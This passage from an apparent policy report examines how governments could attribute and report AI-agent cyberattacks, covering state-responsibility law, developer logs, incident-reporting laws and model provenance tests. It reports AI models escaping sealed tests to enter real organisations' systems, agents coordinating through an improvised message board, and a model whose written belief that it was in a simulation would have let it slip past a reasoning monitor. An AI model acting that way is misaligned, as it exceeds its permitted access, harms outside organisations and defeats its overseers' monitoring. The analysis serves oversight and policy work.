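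A state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards if, under Article 11, it "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct as its own. In 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the International Court of Justice did not consider the initial attack an act of Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, and from that point the court treated it as the state's act. Praise alone would probably not amount to adoption. But if a government discovered a private group's AI agent inside a rival's power grid and decided to keep it there for its own purposes, Article 11 could apply.

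None of these rules normally covers a private developer's accident. Suppose an American company's model breaks out of a test and disables a foreign network. The company is not a government body, it was not exercising public authority, and nobody in government told it to attack anything. The US government may regulate the company, buy its products and even have inspected the model, but that does not give it effective control over the test. The same reasoning applies to a private Chinese developer. State ownership alone would not usually make the accident attributable to the state, since international law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. A foreign government may find this hard to accept, especially if the company also works for the armed forces.

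### What a state owes once it knows

A government may have a legal duty to act on what it knows about an incident it did not cause. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. No court ever established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it concluded that no one could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. Albania should have told shipping about the minefield and warned the approaching warships, but it did neither.

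In the Corfu Channel case, the court relied partly on a general principle that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers usually call this duty due diligence. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, but not to guarantee success. The reasonable step for Albania was to warn of the mines, and it owed that warning regardless of who had laid them.

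The hard part was proving that Albania knew about the mines, which the court refused to assume simply because they were in its waters. It relied instead on the close watch Albania kept on the strait and on lookout posts from which guards should have seen the minelaying. An AI agent on a rented server is much harder to see than a ship laying mines. If an agent attacked Chengdu from a data centre in Virginia, the United States would probably have no duty to act until someone told it or its own agencies noticed.

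The duty of due diligence depends mainly on territory, so it can fall on a different government than a duty triggered by ownership. If criminals ran a Chinese open-weight model on American servers, the duty would fall on the United States because they were using its territory. China would have no comparable duty just because one of its companies had trained the model. Some lawyers might argue that states should also control dangerous exports, including model weights, but that would extend the Corfu principle well beyond the facts of the case.

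In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, applied a version of the principle to computer networks. Under one of the group's voluntary norms, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts by digital means. A follow-up report in 2021 said that a state which learns of such activity, or is notified of it in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps in response. The experts did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks. They added that notifying a state about activity on its territory does not in itself imply that the state is responsible.

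The United States does not accept that a general duty of due diligence is already binding law in cyberspace. In a 2021 statement to the UN, it said it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to support such a duty. If the United States failed to act on a Chinese warning, it might therefore breach a norm it has endorsed without, in its view, breaking the law. A written duty to notify would avoid much of this dispute, because China could point to a specific promise.

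### How much proof a government needs

International law has no single standard of proof for attribution. The International Court of Justice demands "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges, such as genocide, though it can be flexible about the kind of evidence it accepts. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had no access to Albanian territory or records, so the court let it rely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. But most accusations about cyberattacks never reach a court, and each government decides for itself when the evidence is good enough to act on.

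Even a strong public case can fail to prove that the operator was acting for the state. Lin gives the example of Mandiant, an American security company that in 2013 accused a unit of the Chinese army of a seven-year espionage campaign. Mandiant traced much of the traffic to Shanghai, found computers with Chinese keyboard settings, and built profiles of several hackers without being certain of their real names. It then showed that a nearby army unit had a similar mission and resources. Mandiant was highly confident in its conclusion but acknowledged that some other well-funded, secret group of Chinese speakers could have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates. That would be an extraordinary coincidence, and most governments would act on such a case, but a court might want more evidence.

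In the 2015 UN report, the experts also agreed that signs of an attack coming from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute the attack to that state, and that governments should substantiate their accusations. They advised states to consider the wider context of an incident and the difficulty of attribution. They did not specify how much evidence a government must have or who must see it.

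The United States and China have filled that gap differently. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, explained the American position in a 2016 speech. He said a state must act reasonably on the information it has, but does not need absolute certainty and has no legal obligation to reveal its evidence before responding. China has asked for more proof when accused. In July 2021, after the United States and its allies blamed China for hacking Microsoft's Exchange email servers, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that linking a cyberattack to a government required extra prudence. He said the technical details the United States had released did not form a complete chain of evidence.

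China also makes accusations. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people as US National Security Agency operatives and accused them of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February. Both countries' positions are partly self-serving, because governments want to protect their own sources when they make accusations and to see the other side's when they are accused. Still, China's demand for evidence is fair. ORF America, a think tank in Washington, considers low confidence and a lack of evidence valid grounds for criticising a public attribution. It also notes that public attributions are rare compared with the number of incidents.

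Publishing more detail can help the accuser. Rid and Buchanan argue that it makes an attribution more credible, lets outside experts improve it and helps other potential victims defend themselves. They also recommend that governments state how likely they think a conclusion is. An American official could then tell Beijing that a Chinese model was probably involved, that the operator was unknown and that there was no sign of state involvement. Beijing could accept the finding about the model without conceding anything about its own conduct.

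### Five cases

The table below applies the four questions to five hypothetical cases. The developer is American unless the table says otherwise.

| Case | Which model? | Who was operating it? | Which firm answers for it? | Which state is responsible in law? | Who could know first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A developer's own test reaches a foreign system | The developer's | The developer | The developer | Normally none; perhaps the United States, if it knew and failed to act | The developer, if it is watching; otherwise the victim |
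| A foreign customer misuses a hosted model | The developer's | The customer, or someone using the customer's account | The customer, if it is a firm; perhaps the developer, if its safeguards were poor | None, unless the operator was acting for a state | The developer |
| Criminals run a stolen copy | The developer's | The criminals | Perhaps the developer, if its security was poor | None, unless a state directed the criminals or knowingly let them use its territory | The victim; the developer may know only of the theft |
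| Someone in a third country modifies a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on rented US servers | A derivative of the Chinese model | The person who rented the servers | Perhaps the server company, if it ignored warnings | None at first; perhaps the United States, if it learned of the attack and failed to act | The victim, then the server company |
| A state contractor carries out an operation | Any model, including a rival country's | The contractor | The contractor, though secrecy laws may protect it | The state that hired it, if it instructed, directed or controlled the operation | The contractor and the state that hired it |

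If a US developer's test goes wrong and causes an intrusion abroad, the victim's government could identify the company correctly and still be wrong to accuse the US government of an attack. That government might also learn of the intrusion before the company did, if nobody was watching the test closely.

The developer of a hosted model can usually identify the account used in an incident but may not know who was using it. Suppose a Chinese citizen in Shenzhen used an American model to attack a hospital group in Chengdu. If the duty to notify depended on who owned the model, this would count as an American incident, even though the operator and the victim were both Chinese. Beijing would still need Washington's help, because the American developer might be the only party able to identify the account.

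When a model is stolen, the thief and the operator may be different people. If a foreign intelligence agency stole the weights and later passed them to criminals, the theft would be an act of that agency's state under Article 4. If the criminals then used the model to attack a hospital, that attack would not automatically be an act of the state, because supplying them with a weapon falls short of effective control. After identifying the thief, an investigator would still have to find out who ran the model and whether they acted on anyone's orders.

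The modified open-weight model involves at least three countries, and each has an honest reason to deny that the incident is its own. China can say that no one there ran the model, the United States can say that no American company trained it, and the third country can say that neither the servers nor the base model came from there. All three governments could be telling the truth while the agent kept attacking hospitals. The company that rented out the servers could probably stop the agent fastest, but it might not know that a customer was running an AI model.

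In the contractor's case, the model is almost useless for identifying the responsible state. An American contractor could use a Chinese open-weight model because it was cheap, capable and hard to trace back to the United States. Legal responsibility would depend on the contractor's relationship with the agency that hired it, and the evidence of that relationship would mostly be in secret contracts and messages.

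An AI agent could also go further than anyone intended. If an agency told a contractor to spy on a telephone company and the contractor's agent spread to a hospital, the agency might say it had never ordered an attack on patients. The Commission's commentary on Article 8 suggests asking whether such conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. That is hard to judge when an agent chooses its own route through a network. The agency would probably know about the hospital before any other government could work out who was responsible, but warning the victim's government could expose the operation.

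## What developers' records can show, and when governments learn of it

If the agent in the Chengdu hospital was running on an American developer's own servers, the developer probably has a record of the attack. An employee who knew what to look for could find the account that gave the agent its instructions and read most of what the agent did. But before Washington can warn Beijing, the developer's systems have to log the activity, someone at the company has to recognise it as an incident, the company has to tell the US government, and the government has to decide to pass the information on. In several incidents of 2026, the logs existed for months before anyone recognised that they recorded an incident.

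### What the logs contain

When an agent uses a hosted model, a program on the operator's machine usually runs the commands the model chooses and sends each result back to the model. The developer can therefore log the operator's instructions, the commands and much of what came back from the victim's network, along with the time, customer account and network address behind each request. Payment records may add a card number or a company name. If log entries from the time staff lost access to patient records contained the addresses of the hospital group's servers, they would come close to proving that the developer's model took part.

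Logs can also show what the operator wanted, which investigators can rarely learn from a victim's computers. An instruction to lock the hospital's files and demand a ransom points to a crime, while one to collect figures on health spending suggests that the agent went beyond a harmless task.

Identifying the person who wrote the instructions is harder. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes a hacking group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The company knew one operator's online name and that this person spoke Russian. It judged the group's methods and targets to be consistent with Russian state espionage, and its attribution also agreed with public reporting about a known group, Midnight Blizzard. Together, this evidence makes a good case for state involvement,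 but the account records alone would not have been enough.

An account can also point to an innocent party. In another case in the Anthropic report, criminals stole a company's access key, the code that a customer's software uses to identify itself to the developer. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anyone who looked only at the name on the account would have blamed the company whose key was stolen.

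Developers have no record of some prompts because they agree with certain business customers not to keep them, an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic says that abusing this arrangement is one way researchers linked to state institutions have avoided its controls. If the Chengdu operator had used such an account, the developer might know who paid for it and how heavily it was used, but not what the operator had asked the model to do.

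### The espionage campaign of 2025

The developer was the first to notice the operation that brought this kind of attack to public attention. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Over the ten days after detection, Anthropic traced the operation, closed the accounts, and contacted the affected organisations and the authorities. The public learned of the operation in November.

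Anthropic's logs were strong evidence that someone had used Claude for the intrusions, but weaker evidence that the Chinese state was responsible. The company published its attribution to China without the account records that outsiders would need to check it. China usually responds to such accusations by saying that it opposes hacking and asking for proof, as it did over the Microsoft Exchange attack. Anthropic's report would not have met that demand, although a company has good reasons to keep its detection methods and customers' data private.

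The case also shows that an ownership trigger can have strange results. Claude is an American model, so if the incident channel had existed in September 2025 and covered each country's own models, Washington might have had to warn the Chinese government about an operation it believed that government was running.

### Resold access and the Kimi episode

Many users never deal directly with the developer. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so users there often go through resellers known as "transfer stations". According to Anthropic, these businesses open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen access keys, then pass their customers' requests through them. The developer's logs show the reseller's account and the address of an intermediate server, which may be in another country. One account can carry requests from many unconnected people. Anthropic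 found that some accounts in a pool used by the Chinese technology company Alibaba also carried requests from two of its competitors, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

A reseller may know a lot about its customers, and some resellers save the conversations to sell them. An investigator might therefore find the real user, but would need help from a business that has been breaking the developer's rules and possibly the law. Anthropic looks for patterns that link suspicious accounts to one organisation, and it can require users to verify their identity. Closing the accounts stops the abuse only until the customer finds other accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

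Anthropic said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. It also saved at least some of the exchanges to train its own models.

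Some of these requests contained sensitive Chinese data. One user submitted surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities, and Anthropic thought the user was probably affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army. An engineer working on a system for a major state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from several Chinese firms. Both users thought they were using a Chinese model, and the engineer had no way of knowing otherwise. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of the same practice and said the forwarded requests had exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

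Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs behind its accusations. But it is hard to see how Anthropic could have described the footage without receiving it. The episode also became part of the diplomacy over the channel when Bessent cited it in his October interview with Axios.

In the Chengdu case, an arrangement like Moonshot's could leave both governments with no reason to think the model was American. Suppose the operator had bought access to Kimi and Moonshot had forwarded the requests to Anthropic's Claude. Chinese investigators would find a Kimi account and conclude that the model was Chinese. Anthropic would find a reseller's account that appeared to be in Singapore, and might not connect the account to China. Moonshot could match the two sets of records, but only by admitting that it had forwarded the requests.

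Even an accurate warning could cause a new dispute. To explain how it knew about the attack, Washington might have to reveal that an American company held Chinese military surveillance data. The company had not sought this data, but Beijing might doubt that.

### Incidents in developers' own tests

A developer that tests its own model is the operator, so it has no customer to identify. It usually keeps a full transcript of what the model did, including any reasoning the model wrote down. Even so, several developers in 2026 did not notice quickly when their tests reached someone else's systems.

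On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems during an exercise that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, although it had difficulty reaching one of them. The other two had not noticed anything.

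Anthropic found the incidents within a day of starting to search, but it started up to three months after they occurred, prompted by a competitor's disclosure of its own failure. The victims could not have reported the incidents because they did not know about them. If one of the victims had been in China, the Chinese government would not have known to ask about the incident.

Anthropic's search also missed an incident. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found that another set of tests had also had internet access and included a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. If Beijing had asked Anthropic in late July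 about an intrusion in January, the company could have answered in good faith that its review had found no such case. A developer's confirmation that its model was involved is therefore much better evidence than its denial.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. The models had been told, falsely, that they had no internet access, and Anthropic thought they had mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. It regretted having made "such strong claims about what Claude believed". A government that had passed on the July explanation would have had to correct it within weeks, and a suspicious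 recipient might have taken the correction as evidence that the first explanation was a cover story.

Better monitoring should shorten these delays. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behavior. But a separate monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most serious incident because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

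In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, OpenAI's staff did see warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided to let the test continue. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. About 1,200 agents eventually found the board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI could be said to have known of the problem in late May, on 27 June or only once the breach came to light, so a law that sets a deadline has to choose between such dates.

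An outside investigator would have had little chance of recognising the model. OpenAI's technical report on the breach says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype not intended for release. Without the developer's logs, investigators would have to rely on tests that compare an unknown model with known ones, and nobody outside the company had this model to compare.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September. OpenAI disclosed further incidents in tests run by outside evaluators, where a configuration error had again given models internet access. When an outside firm builds the test, that firm and the developer may each hold part of the records. In Anthropic's case, neither the company nor its evaluation partner had realised that the test machines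 were online.

A government can also be the operator. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the model had deliberately been given internet access. Because the developer was American, an ownership trigger could have required the United States to warn China about this British test if the affected system had been in China.

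### The Medicare case, day by day

The best-documented delay occurred in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then got into the Medicare statistics service. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) noted that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the incident to 18 June. The dates probably differ because it was still 18 June in California.

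OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what it called billions of evaluation and training runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at the agency saw the email until the afternoon of 11 September, and staff then spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

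Up to 54 days therefore passed before OpenAI had documented the incident, another 29 before it told the victim, and nine more before the news reached the top of the Australian government. Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). His complaint was fair for the 29 days, when OpenAI already knew whose system its agent had entered. His own government was responsible for some of the delay, partly because of how OpenAI sent the news. OpenAI stated in its email that one of its models had got in, but the email arrived like any other tip about a "security vulnerability", and the agency first handled it as one.

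The harm seems to have been small. When Albanese announced the incident in late September, he said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). An agent that locked patient records would have attracted attention sooner. But the hospital in Chengdu would have noticed the damage, not the model that caused it, and finding the cause might still have required a search of billions of transcripts.

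OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency, and no US federal law required it to go through the American government. This was the quickest sensible way to reach an ally, but it means the American government could have learned of the incident after the Australian government did.

### What developers must report

American states have moved ahead of the federal government in requiring developers to report incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025) has applied since January 2026. It calls timely reporting essential so that public authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the approach as trusting companies, which have most of the expertise, to manage risks while giving government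 the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own incident-reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if lives are in imminent danger |
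| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of such models | The state government | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; five days for a serious cyber breach under a voluntary code |
| China's cyber-incident rules, in force since November 2025 | The operator of the affected network | Cyberspace regulators or the police, depending on the network | Usually one to four hours for the more serious incidents |
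| US executive order of June 2026 | Nobody; developers may offer models for testing before release | Federal security and technical agencies | No deadline for incidents |

SB 53 covers fewer incidents than its stated purpose suggests. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it causes death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly analysis of the bill defines as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it must report when a model deceives it to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, examined the Hugging Face breach and found that three of these four categories did not apply and that it was doubtful whether the deception category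 did.

California's officials reached a similar conclusion. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI and outside investigators had made the details public anyway. The company has since asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the governor's office published recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These proposals are not yet binding.

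The Chengdu attack might not be reportable under SB 53 even if patients died. If a criminal customer told the agent to attack the hospital, the developer arguably never lost control of the model, and a death toll below 50 would not count as a catastrophe unless the damage was enormous. The developer could find the attack in its logs, close the account, and have no duty to tell California.

European law is broader in some respects. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including those that seriously harm a person's health or seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Because American developers sell their models in Europe, the AI Office in Brussels could learn of an incident involving an American model from a report that no agency in Washington had seen. The Act does not make the AI Office a channel between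 the United States and China, so the report might not reach either government.

China's rules require the operator of a damaged network to report a sufficiently serious incident within hours, though it may send the basic facts first and explain the cause later. In the Chengdu case, Beijing would therefore probably hear of the break-in on the day it happened, without knowing which model was responsible. The American developer might know which model it was but have no duty to report the incident, or have 15 days to do so.

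The federal framework of June 2026 does little to close this gap. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the framework encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, for classified tests of what the models could do in a cyberattack. Officials might learn from these tests that a model could break into a hospital, but not that it had done so. The text of SB 53 published by the California Legislature allows California to accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of its own, even if these require no report to the state, but a purely voluntary testing programme would hardly qualify.

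Developers also share information voluntarily. Anthropic says it passed intelligence from its misuse cases to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves the company to judge what is appropriate. It also points out that AI providers will keep seeing threats that governments cannot see. Because a government cannot ask for information it does not know exists, this is a better argument for a legal duty to share than for voluntary sharing, though it is a reasonable argument for both.

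### Whether a state knows what its developer knows

On 12 August OpenAI knew that its agent had entered the Medicare system. It is much less clear that the US government knew, since a government does not automatically know what a company's employees know. Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge, which a party has, from constructive knowledge, which the law treats a party as having because it should have found out. If a duty to notify covered only incidents of which a government had actual knowledge, the US government could have stayed silent about the Medicare incident until someone told it.

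If the duty to notify began only when a government knew of an incident, a government that required no reports from its developers would have fewer incidents to disclose than one that required many. A standard of constructive knowledge, which also covers what a government should have known, would remove part of this advantage. International law already uses this standard in some areas. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, "or should normally have learned", of a serious risk. The duty to notify in the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents does not mention knowledge, so governments have to make sure that power stations report accidents to them.

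Either approach would be hard to apply to AI today. A nuclear regulator licenses every reactor and knows where each one is, but the US government has no comparable list of test runs, and even Anthropic could not find all of its own incidents at the first attempt. A rule that the United States should have known about the January incident by February would hold the government to a standard the developer had failed to meet. A narrower rule is easier to defend. It would treat a government as knowing what a developer has already recognised, or what the government would have learned from a reasonable reporting law. Under it, one could fairly expect the US government to have known about the Medicare incident by late August, but not on 19 June.

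When the company itself knew can be just as contentious. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, started the 72-hour clock when a developer learned of an incident or learned enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Under that standard, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI's clock for the Hugging Face incident should have started before anyone at the company used the word "breach". The staff who let the test continue on 27 June would presumably reply that they had seen odd behavior in an experiment, not an attack on an outsider.

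One part of a government may also know something the rest does not. Developers file their SB 53 reports confidentially through a portal that Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs. The state may forward these reports to the federal government but does not have to. In international law, California's officials are organs of the United States, like federal officials, so a foreign government could argue that a report filed in Sacramento gave the United States actual knowledge. The United States could then be in breach of a duty to notify even though no federal official had read the report.

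Federal officials have a similar problem among themselves, which the Asia Society analysis calls an "expertise-authority gap". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing advanced models and has agreements with the main American developers, but it is not a regulator and cannot control a model's release. The National Security Agency has more power and more secrets to protect. Bessent has the president's confidence but only a small staff. China also divides responsibility among several ministries, the police and the armed forces, and no body there has clear authority to assess the risks of advanced models. A developer's report could reach an official who lacks either the expertise to understand it or access to the channel.

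Even a well-informed government would have to choose to send the warning, and neither side has published a threshold to guide that choice. Suppose OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese ministry's statistics service instead of Australia's. The company would probably have hesitated to email the ministry and gone to Washington first. Officials there would have had a report that an American model was inside a Chinese government network, but the developer would still have been working out why, and there would have been no sign that Beijing had noticed. A prompt warning might have prevented a later accusation of espionage, but officials could easily have decided to wait for a fuller explanation.

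## Identifying a model by provenance tests and fingerprints

If the agent in the Chengdu hospital ran on weights that someone had downloaded or stolen, no developer has a log of the attack, so investigators have to identify the model without one. They may look for a fingerprint, a feature that distinguishes a model from others, such as an unusual reply to a particular question. They may also run a provenance test, a statistical test of whether a model or a text derives from a given model.

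Researchers designed most of these methods for commercial disputes. A company that publishes a model under a licence may want to know whether a competitor is selling it under another name. A customer who pays for an expensive model may wonder whether the seller is secretly supplying a cheaper one. In both cases, the tester can query the suspect model. After a break-in, investigators may have only damaged computers and some logs, so a method that does very well in a published experiment can still be useless to them.

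### Natural and planted fingerprints

Natural fingerprints arise in ordinary training. Developers choose different data and put it in a different order, so their models differ in the words they use most, the mistakes they make and how they recover from errors. A developer adds planted fingerprints before releasing a model, for instance by training it to give a fixed reply to a secret phrase. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a generator that can write a new phrase and reply into a model without a separate training run each time. A developer could use it to mark each customer's copy differently and, if a copy turned up on a criminal's server, trace it to that customer.

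Investigators can look for natural fingerprints in any model, even if its developer never expected anyone to need to identify it. A planted fingerprint helps only if the developer added it before the weights were released or leaked.

Investigators' options also depend on their access to the suspect model. If police in the third country seize the rented server, they may find the weights. An unaltered copy of a published model would match the original byte for byte, so investigators could identify it without a statistical test. A fine-tuned copy would not match exactly, but its weights would usually remain close to the original's.

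If the gang bought its agent as an online service, investigators might instead open an account and query the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before writing each one it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next. Many services return only text, but some also return probabilities. These reveal more, because two models can produce the same word while giving it quite different probabilities.

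On the first day in Chengdu, investigators would have any ransom note, any scripts the agent left behind, and the hospital's record of the agent's commands. They would not have the model's weights or a way to query it.

### Agreement with a suspected parent

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, because changing it a lot would cost almost as much as training a new one. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this to check whether a suspect model descends from a candidate parent. The tester sends both models the same short prompts and counts how often they reply with the same first token. The prompts have to leave the next word open, so "To be or not to" would be useless because nearly every model would continue it with "be".

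Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester uses control models to establish how much agreement is normal. The controls do similar work to the candidate parent but are certainly not ancestors of the suspect. The tester concludes that the suspect is a derivative only if it agrees with the candidate parent significantly more often than with any control.

Suppose the suspect model agrees with the candidate parent on 44% of prompts and with the closest control model on 40%. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries with 3,000 prompts, but about once in ten with 500, so the tester could claim a match only with the larger set.

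Nikolić and his co-authors tried the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights. Using 3,000 prompts per model, they found 80–90% of the true derivatives, and 90–95% of the matches they reported were correct. They did about as well with 500 prompts when they chose prompts on which the known models tended to disagree. The tested models were much smaller than the one an attacker would probably choose, since many of the strongest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of weights.

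About 95% of the reported matches were correct with up to 1,000 prompts, but the proportion fell with more prompts because the test began to pick up resemblances unrelated to descent. Two medical models from different companies, for example, can give very similar answers because they do the same job. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls picked at random, 55% of matches were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and fewer than 10% in a more varied collection. The experiments assumed that nobody had tried to disguise a model's origin.

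Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that independently trained models can behave more like each other than like their own derivatives if they learned from similar data. This matters for an international incident because American and Chinese developers train on much of the same public web text. When a test finds a close match between two models, the best explanation is often that one descends from the other, but investigators would still have to rule out other explanations, such as similar training data.

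### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi and his co-authors avoid this problem by looking for traces of the order in which a model saw its training data, which an unrelated model could share only by luck. They call these traces palimpsestic, after the palimpsest, a parchment that has been scraped clean and reused but still shows some of the older writing. Developers normally shuffle their training data and then work through it in that order, and the finished model remembers passages from late in training slightly better than passages from early on. Another company could train on the same passages, but it would have shuffled them differently.

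To run the test, the developer takes a large sample of its training passages and notes the position of each in the original order. It then measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the developer can correct for this with the probabilities from an unrelated model. It then checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probabilities to later passages than to earlier ones. For a model with no connection to that training run, the correlation between position and probability should be close to zero.

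The correlations are very small, between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become unmistakable when the sample is large enough. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 derivatives of Pythia and OLMo, two families of research models with public training data. The base models had 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the odds of such a strong correlation arising by chance were about one in 100 million or lower. Three of the weakest results came from small models whose later training had hidden their origin from the test but also made them much worse.

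The test also unexpectedly revealed that one widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the data than its documentation stated. The two versions were nearly the same, so this is good evidence that the method detects the specific training run and not just a general likeness.

If the developer shuffled its data, it can calculate exactly how often the test would produce a false match. The agreement test has no such guarantee, because its errors depend on how well the tester chose the controls. The shuffle-based test needs a lot of data, however. For their main results, Kuditipudi and his co-authors ran 100,000 tokens through the suspect models for Pythia derivatives and 5 million for OLMo derivatives. The test can work on a service that returns only text, because a tester can estimate the probabilities from the replies.

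Another version of the test is for investigators who have only text. Its simpler form searches the text for short runs of words that also occur in the training data and checks whether they come disproportionately from late in training. Kuditipudi and his co-authors say this form needs several hundred thousand tokens. In their tests of an unmodified Pythia model, the typical result passed the usual 5% significance threshold only at about 1.3 million tokens, or roughly a million words. When the model had received further training, even 19 million tokens gave borderline evidence at best. A ransom note is too short for this form of the test, but a developer could use it to estimate how much of the text on a social media site came from its model.

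The other form needs far less text but much more computing. The developer repeats the last part of training several times from a late checkpoint, shuffling the data differently each time, then checks whether the text in question is more probable under the real model than under these retrained versions. With toy models that wrote children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for a clear result. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 640 tokens, the typical result was strong, with about a one in 700 probability of arising by chance, but a quarter of the trials missed the 5% threshold. On the toy models, the method also stopped working after the original was fine-tuned on about 1% as much data as it was first trained on.

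A ransom note of 500 words might therefore be long enough to test, at least if the gang had not modified the model much. But Beijing could not test for an American model without help, because only the developer has the training data and knows its order. The developer could run the test privately and announce the result, but Beijing would have to take it on trust. Kuditipudi and his co-authors suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check the result. The developer would still need to show that it had not written the list after the incident, which it could do by depositing a sealed copy with a neutral body when training ends.

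### Shared mistakes

The same odd wrong answers on two exam papers are much stronger evidence of copying than the same right answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) applies this reasoning to models. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars work out which copy came from which by tracing the variations that scribes passed on.

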